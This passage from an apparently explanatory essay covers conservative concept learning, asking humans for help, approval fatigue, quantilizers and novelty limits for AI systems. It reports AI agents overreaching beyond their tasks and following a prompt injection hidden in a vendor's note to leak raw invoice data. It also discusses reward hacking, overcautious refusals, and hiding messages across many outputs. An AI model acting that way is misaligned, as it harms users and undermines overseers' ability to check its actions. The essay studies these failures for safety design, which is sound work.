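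The largest gain in helpfulness, more than a full point, was on malicious prompts. Part of that gain probably comes from the automated scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher one, even if the advice doesn't help with the user's task. All the prompts concerned sensitive topics, so the experiment doesn't show how often GPT-5 refuses ordinary requests.

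### Access for verified professionals

A general explanation won't help a virologist who needs the details. Developers have therefore begun to relax their filters for people whose identity and work they have checked. The base rate of misuse is lower among these users. If they are a hundred times less likely to misuse a model than other users, a request that would otherwise have a 1 per cent chance of being harmful has about a 0.01 per cent chance from one of them. The same threshold then lets far more of their work through.

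By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and their information security. It has since made this kind of exemption part of how it releases models. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with safeguards suited to work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only through trusted access.

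OpenAI has similar programmes. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers" in the life sciences, and offers selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics. For computer security, it began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported plans to extend the pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

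Verification spares users some refusals but adds paperwork and security rules. OpenAI requires individual users of its cybersecurity programme to use a hardware security key and stricter account settings, and they can lose access if they stop meeting these conditions. OpenAI warns that verified users will still have some requests refused. Independent researchers and small laboratories may find it harder to qualify for programmes that look for an established institution. Neither company appears to have published how much verified access reduces refusals, or how often verified users misuse it.

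### Questions that people stop asking

A refusal rate includes only the requests that people make, so it can fall because people have stopped asking. Suppose users send 100,000 requests a day, 1,000 of them about biology, and a filter wrongly blocks half of the biology requests. The refusal rate is 0.5 per cent. If biologists then give up on four-fifths of their questions, the filter blocks 100 requests out of 99,200, and the rate falls to about 0.1 per cent even though the filter hasn't changed. Every day 800 questions go unasked, including 400 that the filter would have allowed.

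The figures also don't measure what happens after a refusal. Some users rephrase the question and lose a minute, while others abandon a project or switch to a model with weaker safeguards. In the last case, the filter hasn't helped the user and may not have prevented any harm. Anthropic acknowledges that many users have complained that Fable 5's safeguards are too broad, but those complaints don't include users who no longer care enough to write.

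Developers could use their own logs to estimate how many questions users hold back because of filters. Anthropic created a natural experiment when it narrowed its biology filter in August. If biologists' questions to Fable 5 then increased much more than questions from users in fields where the filters stayed the same, the difference would roughly measure how many questions biologists had been holding back.

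## Asking a person about doubtful cases

When a filter detects that it can't classify a biologist's question as harmful or harmless, it can refer the question to a person instead of blocking it. It then adds the person's answer to its training examples and redraws the concept boundary to fit them.

In the number game, the doubtful numbers are those that some of the four rules include and others exclude. Suppose the true rule is "primes from 3 to 19" and the first new number is 9. The system asks the person whether 9 belongs, and the answer "no" eliminates both rules about odd numbers. If 7 comes next, the system asks again, and "yes" eliminates the bare list. Only the prime rule is left, so the system stops asking.

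A system can also search for doubtful cases. In the tank parable, Taylor and colleagues suggest that the system could find or generate a picture of an American tank on a sunny day. Once someone labels that picture, the system can learn whether brightness matters.

### Knowing what it knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this procedure into a formal standard called KWIK learning. The learner starts with a list of possible rules. An adversary picks the true rule from the list and then chooses every case. For each case the learner must either give the right answer or say "I don't know", and it sees the right answer only if it says "I don't know". A single wrong answer fails the run, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a limit, ideally one that grows at most polynomially with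 the size of the problem.

If the list of rules is finite and the answers are reliable, the learner can ask whenever the remaining rules disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with H rules asks at most H − 1 questions. In Li and colleagues' example, the owner of a bar knows that one regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to stop him, but doesn't know who the two are. With 20 regulars there are 380 possible pairs, so the owner needs at most 379 answers to predict whether there will be a fight on any evening, even though the regulars can form more than a million groups.

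Since the adversary chooses the cases, the guarantee holds even when the system's behaviour affects what it sees next, for example when spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter.

The list can even be infinite if the rules are simple enough. For example, a route planner may know that the cost of a road is a weighted sum of d features but not know the weights. It can work out the cost of any road whose features are a combination of those it has already seen, so it needs at most d answers. If the answers are noisy, the known limit rises to about d³/ε⁴, where ε is the error it may make. Noise is expensive even for a single case. To estimate a probability to within ε, the learner needs

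ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

answers. If people disagree about whether a burrito is acceptable, and the robot wants to know the share who would accept it to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent certainty, it has to ask 738 of them.

Efficient methods exist only for simple families of rules, such as short lists and weighted sums of a few features. Suppose each burrito has 40 yes-or-no features, and a good burrito must have all the features on some unknown list. A learner that rejects every burrito it is unsure about will make at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of a million questions. These mistakes are all false negatives, so they are acceptable in a goal classifier as long as someone tells it which good burritos it rejected.

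KWIK learning also fails if the true rule isn't on the list. Suppose the person playing the number game has "all prime numbers" in mind, and the system asks about 23. The person truthfully answers "yes", which eliminates every rule except "all odd numbers". The system now accepts 9 and 15 without asking, though neither is prime. It gets answers only to the questions it asks, so it never receives one that would correct this mistake.

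Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the true rule is among the learner's candidate rules. They found that learning can then be much slower, even for simple problems. Taylor and colleagues add that when the rules are weighted sums of features, the number of labels a person has to provide may grow exponentially with the number of features. Taylor and colleagues wanted a learner that also asks when it notices that none of its rules fits the world well.

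### When a mistake can't be undone

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list's perfect answers with a mentor who acts. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never sees the probabilities, since in real life we only find out whether a catastrophe happened.

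The agent also has to be able to apply advice about one input to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*. If π(x) is the mentor's action on input x, and μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there, they assume

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance from x to x′)

for some constant L. In words, the advice for x′ is nearly as safe as the right advice for x if the two inputs are close.

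Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. If the rate at which the agent asks questions falls towards zero as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid.

In the proof, many tiny risks add up to a near-certain catastrophe. Suppose inputs are random points between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the agent has two actions. Suppose also that the range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Which action is safe varies between sections without any pattern. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It will take about 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, which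 leaves it about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family. Their result holds for a family with finite VC dimension if the inputs come from distributions that aren't too concentrated on a few points. If the family meets the stricter condition of finite Littlestone dimension, the result holds even when an adversary chooses every input. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner that always answers.

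The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy and usually follows one of the policies that have predicted the mentor well. It asks the mentor at random steps and uses the answers to update the weights. It also asks whenever it has not seen the mentor take its intended action in a similar case. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar inputs keeps each mistake small. Both the regret and the share of steps on which it asks then go to zero as T grows.

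Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved a tighter limit on questions, but with a slightly looser limit on regret, and extended the result to agents whose actions affect which situations they face later. Such an agent may have to choose at the start between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to none. It can't learn which is which by trying, because nobody resets it if it picks the wrong one. If it can ask a mentor, its average reward per step approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks still goes to zero. The proof relies on the total risk of a serious deviation over the whole run becoming very small, so that the average loss would be small even if a deviation wiped out all later reward.

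If n numbers describe each situation and the agent takes T steps, the bounds on its regret and on the share of steps on which it asks a question both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. With n = 1 and 100 million steps, the agent asks about a million times and makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most about 1 in 10,000 to the risk, so together they add at most about 1 per cent. Both bounds are much weaker when n is larger.

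| Numbers describing a situation | Share of questions in a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^404 |

These are worst-case limits for an agent that starts with no data, and Plaut and colleagues expect that some initial examples could improve them considerably. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It needs to be given the family of policies, and it has to measure perfectly how far a new situation is from earlier ones. Measuring that distance reliably is still an open problem.

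The measure of distance matters as much here as it did for the conservative concept of a burrito. Advice about a wholesome burrito carries over safely to other burritos only if poisoned ones are far from it by that measure. The mentor also matters, because an agent that serves an unknown poison has zero regret if the mentor would have served it.

### Unusual steps in a plan

Yudkowsky proposed asking people less often. On Arbital he describes a system that prefers conservative plans, whose steps resemble those in plans people have already approved. To make a burrito, it would buy ingredients and cook them rather than design a nanomachine. Sometimes an unusual plan may be better in another way, such as having fewer side effects than any ordinary plan. The system could then show the user the critical step, here building the nanomachine, before going ahead.

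The flags are meant to catch failures in other safeguards. Suppose the system has a rule against large side effects, but a loophole permits a plan to turn all matter within reach into pink cars. The plan would include steps like taking stars apart, which resemble nothing that anyone has approved, so the system would flag them for the user instead of carrying them out automatically. The user could refuse these steps without knowing about the loophole.

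Yudkowsky conceded that this has "the standard problems with user checking". Asking the user also misses plans that do harm through a series of ordinary steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent whose user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice data into a file. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so neither the system nor the user has reason to find this step unusual.

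### Ten hours of questions

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and refers 2 per cent of them to a person. At three minutes each, the 200 questions take 10 hours, which is more than one person's working day. A more cautious threshold that refers 5 per cent raises the work to 25 hours. If the reviewer earns $30 an hour, each question costs $1.50, or $300 a day at the 2 per cent rate. The $1.50 is the cost of a referral in Chow's rule, and it would rarely be worth spending that much to ask about a burrito that earns $2.

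Reviewers may take less than three minutes, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who don't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Those who had to approve or block each of its 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. At that pace, 200 questions would take less than half an hour. But seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading the user's private messages, and people blocked only 60 per cent of these.

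Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Nearly nine in ten people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many users might welcome. About a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

### Dangers that reviewers can't see

If a burrito contains a poison that nobody has heard of, asking a person won't help, because they will see an ordinary burrito and approve it. A KWIK learner then discards every rule that excludes this burrito, including the true one, and serves the next one like it without asking. Allowing for noisy answers helps if people make random mistakes, but here everyone would make the same mistake.

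Software provides a close parallel. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. They readily noticed a problem when the fault caused a visible failure, but when the code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic tests, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it.

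The obvious remedy is to give reviewers more information, which Hossain and colleagues tested with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. One group saw only a short description of the action. A second also saw its exact details, and a third saw those details plus the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. A fourth saw the same facts as the log, organised around a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice data.

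The last column of the table applies these results to the robot. It assumes that the robot rates a burrito as 90 per cent likely to be good, and that reviewers judge burritos as accurately as the volunteers judged requests.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Chance the burrito is good after one approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 93.8% |
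| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 94.9% |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 96.0% |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 97.0% |

More information clearly helped. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but after adjustment the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point decline. Even with the best display, one approval leaves the burrito below the robot's threshold of 99 per cent. Two independent approvals would be enough, but the second adds nothing if neither reviewer can see the poison.

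A system also has to trace a consequence before it can tell a reviewer about it. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which records where each file's contents came from, detected 89 per cent of the violations in a separate test, so reviewers would get no warning about the other 11 per cent. Hossain and colleagues also cite a finding from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that an interface which helped people find agents' errors faster also gave them false confidence.

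In the case of the unknown poison, improving the robot's question may help more than finding a better reviewer. A reviewer asked only "Is this burrito safe?" can do no more than look at it. If the robot reports that the burrito contains a compound found in none of the approved ones, the reviewer can order a test or refuse the burrito as unfamiliar, even without knowing that the compound is poisonous. The robot can report this only if it represents the compound and treats it as a relevant difference.

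### Approval by habit

People may stop looking for dangers even when they could recognise them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming tool approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

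Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The low early rate suggests that fatigue explains only part of the problem. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic had a product to promote, however. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users.

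Some users stop answering approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of those 105, and some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 of the 105, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

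Letting people set rules in advance, when they can decide calmly and only once, didn't provide the protection one might expect in Yan's study. Yan gave one group four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things, and let them choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond its task, they approved 67 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent among people who had to review every action. Overall, the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

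People seem to examine some questions more closely than others. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but 3 per cent of its individual requests. This somewhat supports asking about a whole plan or its critical step, as Yudkowsky suggested, rather than about every command. But users may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the figure doesn't show that they notice dangerous ones.

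Another option is to let a classifier answer most of the questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flags. In an early test, the filter alone flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, 10,000 harmless actions a day would give human reviewers 850 questions and more than 42 hours of work. Adding the slower check reduced false alarms to 0.4 per cent, or 40 a day, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent in a small set of 52 real cases.

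A blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task, and the system asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

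Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. They can spend longer on each question if an automated check handles the other changes, but they won't necessarily do so. A third group in Yan's study had such a check, which referred only ten of the 18 actions to them. Seven of those ten went beyond the task, and people approved these seven 46 per cent of the time.

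## Allowing a limited amount of novelty

Because people approve many dangerous requests, designers may prefer a system that stays close to instances they already trust. Banning all novelty would bring back the narrowest boundary, so several proposals allow a fixed amount of novelty. How much freedom this gives the system depends on whether designers measure novelty by the size of the region a concept accepts, the probability that an ordinary process would produce an instance, or the features the instance shares with known ones.

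### The smallest region that holds most ordinary instances

Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, define the minimum-volume set, the smallest region that holds a chosen share of ordinary instances, as

G* = arg min { μ(G) : P(G) ≥ α },

where P(G) is the probability that an instance from the natural distribution falls in region G, μ(G) is the size of the region, and α is the required share. The designers choose α. If they set it at 95 per cent, the system will reject at most 5 per cent of ordinary burritos, and they know this without having seen a single bad one.

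In practice, the learner has to estimate the region from examples. If it chooses from a million candidate regions, about 88,000 examples are enough, by Scott and Nowak's bound, to find with 95 per cent probability a region that holds at least 93 per cent of ordinary instances and is no larger than the smallest candidate that holds 95 per cent of them.

The designers also choose μ, and the effect of this choice is easier to overlook. Suppose ordinary screwdrivers are equally likely to have any length from 5 to 35 centimetres, and the region must include 90 per cent of them. If the designers measure screwdrivers by weight, which grows with the cube of length, the smallest region runs from 5 to 32 centimetres and leaves out the longest. If they use a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of length counts the same, the smallest region runs from 8 to 35 centimetres and leaves out the shortest.

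Choosing μ amounts to guessing how bad instances are distributed. If bad burritos were distributed according to μ, the minimum-volume set would be the best Neyman-Pearson classifier, since it would accept 95 per cent of good burritos and as few bad ones as possible. But a burrito with a trace of botulinum differs very little from a safe one, so a region drawn around ordinary burritos will probably include it.

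### A charge for open space

Instead of fixing the share of ordinary instances, designers can charge the learner for every unit of volume it accepts. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise

P(C) − λ vol(C),

where C is the accepted region and λ is the price of a unit of volume. The best region contains every place where the density of ordinary instances is above λ. Scott and Nowak consider it more natural to set a share than a density, because the density is generally unknown and designers have little basis for choosing a level.

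In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) applied a similar penalty to classifiers that also learn from negative examples. In *open-set recognition*, a classifier encounters kinds of things that were absent from its training. In their example, a classifier has learned a plane that separates dogs from birds and frogs. It also accepts a raccoon that is far from every training example, because the raccoon falls on the same side of the plane as the dogs.

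They call the space far from known examples open space, and define the *open-space risk* of a classifier f as

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains O and all the positive examples. The ratio is the share of the accepted region that lies far from the data. Training then minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f),

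where R_E is the error on the training examples. The designers set λ, and a lower value makes open space relatively more expensive.

Suppose the known dogs fill a disc of radius 1, and S is a disc of radius 10 around the same centre. If a straight boundary touches the edge of the smaller disc, 98 per cent of the region it accepts is open space. Scheirer and colleagues' method adds a second boundary parallel to the first. If the second boundary touches the opposite edge, the accepted region shrinks to a strip, but 92 per cent of the strip is still open space, so the classifier may still accept the raccoon.

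In the number game, penalizing open-space risk succeeds where a heavy penalty on false positives failed. Suppose open space means every number outside the range from 3 to 19. Then 41 of the 50 numbers up to 100 that "all odd numbers" accepts are in open space, a risk of 82 per cent. The other three rules have a risk of zero. Since all four rules have zero training error, even a tiny penalty on this risk eliminates "all odd numbers". The penalty can't separate the other three, because it doesn't apply to anything near the examples. The result also depends on where the designers decided that open space begins.

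### Bits of unnaturalness

Jessica Taylor's 2015 post *Learning a concept using only positive examples* measures novelty by probability instead of size. Let b(x) be the probability of burrito x under the natural distribution, and f(x) the probability that the new system makes it. The system's *bits of unnaturalness* are

N = max log₂(f(x)/b(x)),

where the maximum runs over all possible burritos. A system with N bits makes no burrito more than 2^N times as often as the natural process does.

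This also limits the harm it can do. Let c(x) be the harm from burrito x, which can be zero but not negative. Since f(x) ≤ 2^N b(x) for every burrito,

Σ f(x)c(x) ≤ 2^N Σ b(x)c(x).

The left side is the expected harm from the system's burritos, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from ordinary ones. The proof uses no other facts about c, so the guarantee covers botulinum, ricin and unknown poisons, and it requires no negative examples. If one ordinary burrito in 10 million kills someone, then at most about one in 100,000 will do so when the system is limited to 6.6 bits.

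Taylor imagined a machine that can print only some burritos. It could sample burritos from the natural distribution and keep only the printable ones. If these are a share p of natural burritos, N is log₂(1/p), or about 20 bits when p is one in a million. Taylor thought even a one-in-a-million burrito was unlikely to be dangerous. If the machine could print only burritos that contained hostile nanomachines, N would be enormous, and a limit on N would stop it from printing one.

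The KL divergence is less strict because it averages over outcomes instead of taking the maximum. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of doing something that the natural process does once in a trillion times, and otherwise behaves naturally. Its KL divergence is only 0.3 bits, but its unnaturalness is 33 bits, because the rare act has become 10 billion times as likely. Only penalising improbable actions may set no limit at all. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) points out that an agent which trades reward against log-probability tends to settle on one action, and all the hidden harm might be in that action.

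The guarantee from every such limit depends on how good b is. If b is a learned imitation that makes dangerous behaviour too likely, the guarantee is correspondingly weak. KL budgets failed in the same way with an ideal imitator.

### Choosing at random from the best 1 per cent

Taylor's *quantilizer*, from a 2016 workshop paper, makes the most useful choice that such a limit allows. It ranks the actions in the natural distribution by expected usefulness and picks one at random from the top share q. Each action in that share becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest are never picked, so N is log₂(1/q). MIRI explained when announcing the paper that picking from the best 1 per cent does at most 100 times as much expected harm as following the natural distribution.

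No strategy with the same limit is more useful on average than this one. The limit allows each action at most 1/q times its natural probability, so the best strategy gives the most useful actions that maximum until the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows how much usefulness this adds if the usefulness of natural actions follows a normal curve.

| Random choice from | Bits | Expected harm multiplied by at most | Average usefulness, in standard deviations above the natural average |
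|---|---|---|---|
| best half | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| best 10% | 3.3 | 10 | 1.8 |
| best 1% | 6.6 | 100 | 2.7 |
| best 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| best millionth | 20 | 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Going from the best 1 per cent to the best millionth less than doubles the gain, but allows 10,000 times as much harm.

Best-of-n sampling from a language model has a similar limit. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the density of the chosen response as nu^(n−1), where u is the fraction of the model's responses that score lower. This density is never more than n, so taking the best of 100 responses also uses at most 6.6 bits. If scores are normally distributed, the average gain is 2.5 standard deviations, slightly below the quantilizer's 2.7.

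The harm can reach the limit, as in the earlier example of a classifier that accepts 10,000 good burritos and 1,000 bad ones. There, 9 per cent of the accepted burritos are bad, and the bad ones are the cheapest. If a quantilizer picks at random from the cheapest 10 per cent, 1,000 of its 1,100 candidates are bad, so its risk of picking a bad one is 91 per cent, ten times the original. A quantilizer is therefore useful only if ordinary instances are already much safer than they need to be.

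Carey compares quantilizers with the alternatives. If ordinary actions are all about equally useful, copying the natural distribution is best, because departing from it risks harm for little gain. A quantilizer does better when some fairly common actions are much more useful than average. If hidden benefits can be as large as hidden harms, only exact copying has a guarantee.

Taylor gave butterfly effects as a case of this last kind. Suppose making a burrito eventually makes history either 1,000 units better or 1,000 units worse, with equal probability. The average effect is zero and the expected harm is 500. A system allowed one bit could make only the burritos with bad effects. Its expected harm would be 1,000, which is within the guarantee, but the average effect would fall from zero to −1,000.

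One objection to systems that aim for "good enough" is that they might build a second system that maximises. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if doing so is extremely unlikely under the natural distribution. If people would do it once in a billion times, a quantilizer that picks from the best 1 per cent of actions would do it at most once in 10 million. Still, LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

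### Harmless novelty and long sequences

Taylor warned that a limit on unnaturalness could paralyse a system, because every new way of making burritos produces burritos that earlier methods would rarely have made. Suppose a new press leaves a harmless pattern on the tortilla that only one natural burrito in a million has. The pattern uses 20 bits, three times the allowance of a quantilizer that picks from the best 1 per cent. Common details also add up. A system that always gives its burritos the same seven independent details, each found in half of natural burritos, uses 7 bits. Taylor saw no clear way to decide which departures are safe.

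The bits also accumulate over many outputs. If each burrito may use 6.6 bits, a sequence of 20 may use 133. This does no extra damage if each burrito can only poison the person who eats it, because the total expected harm is still at most 100 times the natural total. But some harm could come from the combination of burritos. Suppose half of natural burritos contain beans. A system that decides each time whether to add beans uses one bit per burrito, so with 1,000 burritos it can encode any 1,000-bit message. Taylor worried that many burritos could together reveal most of the distribution f, which might contain dangerous messages.

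Taylor suggested limiting the process that produces f. For example, the system could pick one recipe at random from the best 1 per cent of natural recipes, then cook from it as people do. The whole sequence of burritos uses only 6.6 bits relative to people who choose a recipe and keep to it, however many the system makes. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead gives an efficient algorithm for agents that make a series of decisions, but it assumes that the costs of those decisions are independent, which isn't true of the message in beans.

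### The radioactive burrito

A biased set of examples can make ordinary instances look impossible. Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, imagines that a distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the world's food. All the example burritos come from this time, so the system learns that burritos have a high level of carbon-14. The level has returned to normal by the time the system starts cooking, so every wholesome burrito it can make has a probability of zero and infinite unnaturalness.

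The designers might try to fix this by giving the system more options. Some of the example burritos contained bits of tin foil, so the learned distribution tolerates a little metal. The system could therefore fill its burritos with nanomachines that remove ordinary carbon-12 until the share of carbon-14 is high enough. This would lower the measured unnaturalness, even though the burritos would be full of nanomachines.

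Taylor commented that such burritos would surely still be very unnatural, since natural ones contain no nanomachines. Armstrong agreed, but replied that these burritos were only improbable, whereas the distribution ruled out all normal burritos. He conceded that he could have chosen a better example.

If the limit is fixed at, say, 20 bits, Taylor's point is enough, because the system makes nothing and the designers notice. The danger arises if the system makes the least unnatural burrito it can, or if its designers keep raising the limit until it makes something. Armstrong's general point also holds. Clever engineering can compensate for a bias in the examples in a way that ordinary cooking can't, so a biased sample favours the kind of engineering that the limit should prevent.

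### Similar in the respects that matter

The designers could avoid Armstrong's problem by leaving carbon-14 out of the comparison. Taylor and colleagues suggested having a system find the important features of its examples, then generate new instances that resemble the examples only in those features. This would also reduce the risk of paralysis, because the system would ignore the pattern from the new press.

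But the system can then give any value to a feature it leaves out. One way to find features is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each instance into a few numbers and reconstructs the instance from them. It tends to keep whatever most improves the reconstruction. A trace of toxin makes up almost none of a burrito, so the autoencoder may drop it. Taylor and colleagues warned that an autoencoder could also have adversarial examples, strange objects that it encodes with the same feature values as training examples.

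They studied such blind spots in a system that has to put a sandwich in a room. Let φ(s) be the features of a state of the world s, and let g be a state in which there is certainly a sandwich. The system tries to maximise

−‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖²,

which is highest when the two sets of features match. If φ contains only what a camera and a scale record, a printed photograph of a sandwich and a rock of the right weight will do. The designers can rule this out by choosing features that also predict later observations, since moving the camera would reveal the paper.

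The system could still connect its sensors to a virtual world where every later observation is consistent with there being a real sandwich. Taylor and colleagues tentatively proposed allowing only features that change slowly. Just before the system enters the virtual world, its features still show that there is no sandwich. If the features can't change suddenly, they will be nearly the same just afterwards, and still far from φ(g). Nobody had yet formalised or tested this idea.

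Bendale (2016) applied open-space risk to a network's features. It introduced a layer called OpenMax, which uses activity in the network's second-to-last layer to estimate the probability that an image belongs to none of the known classes. OpenMax greatly reduced the number of obvious errors and provably limits open-space risk, but the limit applies to distances between features. If the network gives a strange image the same features as a dog, the distance between them is zero and OpenMax treats them identically. The guarantees for learning from a mentor share this weakness.

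### Setting the limit for language models

A developer who sets a KL budget for a language model usually has to find a good value by trial and error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows how to estimate in advance, using only samples from the original model, the largest gain in reward that any training method could achieve within a given budget. Developers can use this estimate to see how much reward they would lose with a tighter budget, but a higher reward doesn't always mean better responses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* gives conditions under which true quality has a turning point as best-of-n searches more widely. It shows that these conditions are the same whether one measures the search by n or by KL divergence. The best budget would be the one where true quality peaks, but finding it requires some measure of true quality.

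Combining several reward models also helps. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that the gap between the result and what the ideal reward would produce shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models, so using four times as many models roughly halves the gap. Errors that all the models share would not average out.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, let the user state the acceptable failure rate and work out the limit on novelty from data. Their method starts with a safe policy π₀, which already meets that rate, and an optimised policy π. It then uses the capped policy

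π_β(a) ∝ min(π(a), βπ₀(a)).

The capped policy is the safe policy when β is very small and the optimised one when β is very large. The method raises β in steps, each time reweighting the safe policy's recorded results to estimate how often the capped policy would fail. It stops before the estimate exceeds the user's limit.

Taylor's guarantee must hold even if the system favours exactly the harmful instances. Prinster and colleagues measure where the failures are, so they can often permit more novelty. But they can measure only failures that someone recognises, so a burrito with an unknown poison would count as a success.

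A looser cap also requires more data, because the method allows for the next action being a failure with the largest possible weight. If the capped policy can make an action 100 times as likely as the safe policy does, the method needs about 9,900 recorded actions to establish a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, even if none of them failed. Apart from a small allowance for how much a single record can change β, this limit holds on average over many actions, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular action is safe.

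Prinster and colleagues tested the method on artificial functions that imitate the design of biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the results. Without a cap, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80 per cent. A moderate cap kept the failure rate within the chosen limit and slightly improved the best designs, probably because the system wasted fewer tests on invalid sequences. Reducing the failure rate from 80 to 60 per cent, for example, doubles the number of valid designs from the same number of tests.

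However, the improvement appeared only at limits above 60 per cent. Such a limit makes sense when a failed design wastes only one computer test, but not when it could poison someone. In another experiment, a system chose which data to learn from under a limit of 20 per cent. It stayed within the limit while its predictions improved, and in some cases it became more accurate than a system without a limit.

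### Counting changes to a protein

Protein designers often use a simpler limit, the number of positions at which a new sequence may differ from a known one. *Protein Design with Guided Discrete Diffusion* (2023) started from an existing antibody and allowed 8 or 32 changes. Eight changes affect about 2.7 per cent of the sequence, and such a low limit also helps keep the antibody binding to the same part of its target. Genetic algorithms, which repeatedly mutate and select sequences, easily exploited the model that predicted quality by moving away from natural sequences to regions where the model had no training data. They produced poor designs with high scores.

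Even eight changes allow about 10^25 different antibodies. Counting changes also gives them all equal weight, although a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin is enough to cause sickle-cell disease.

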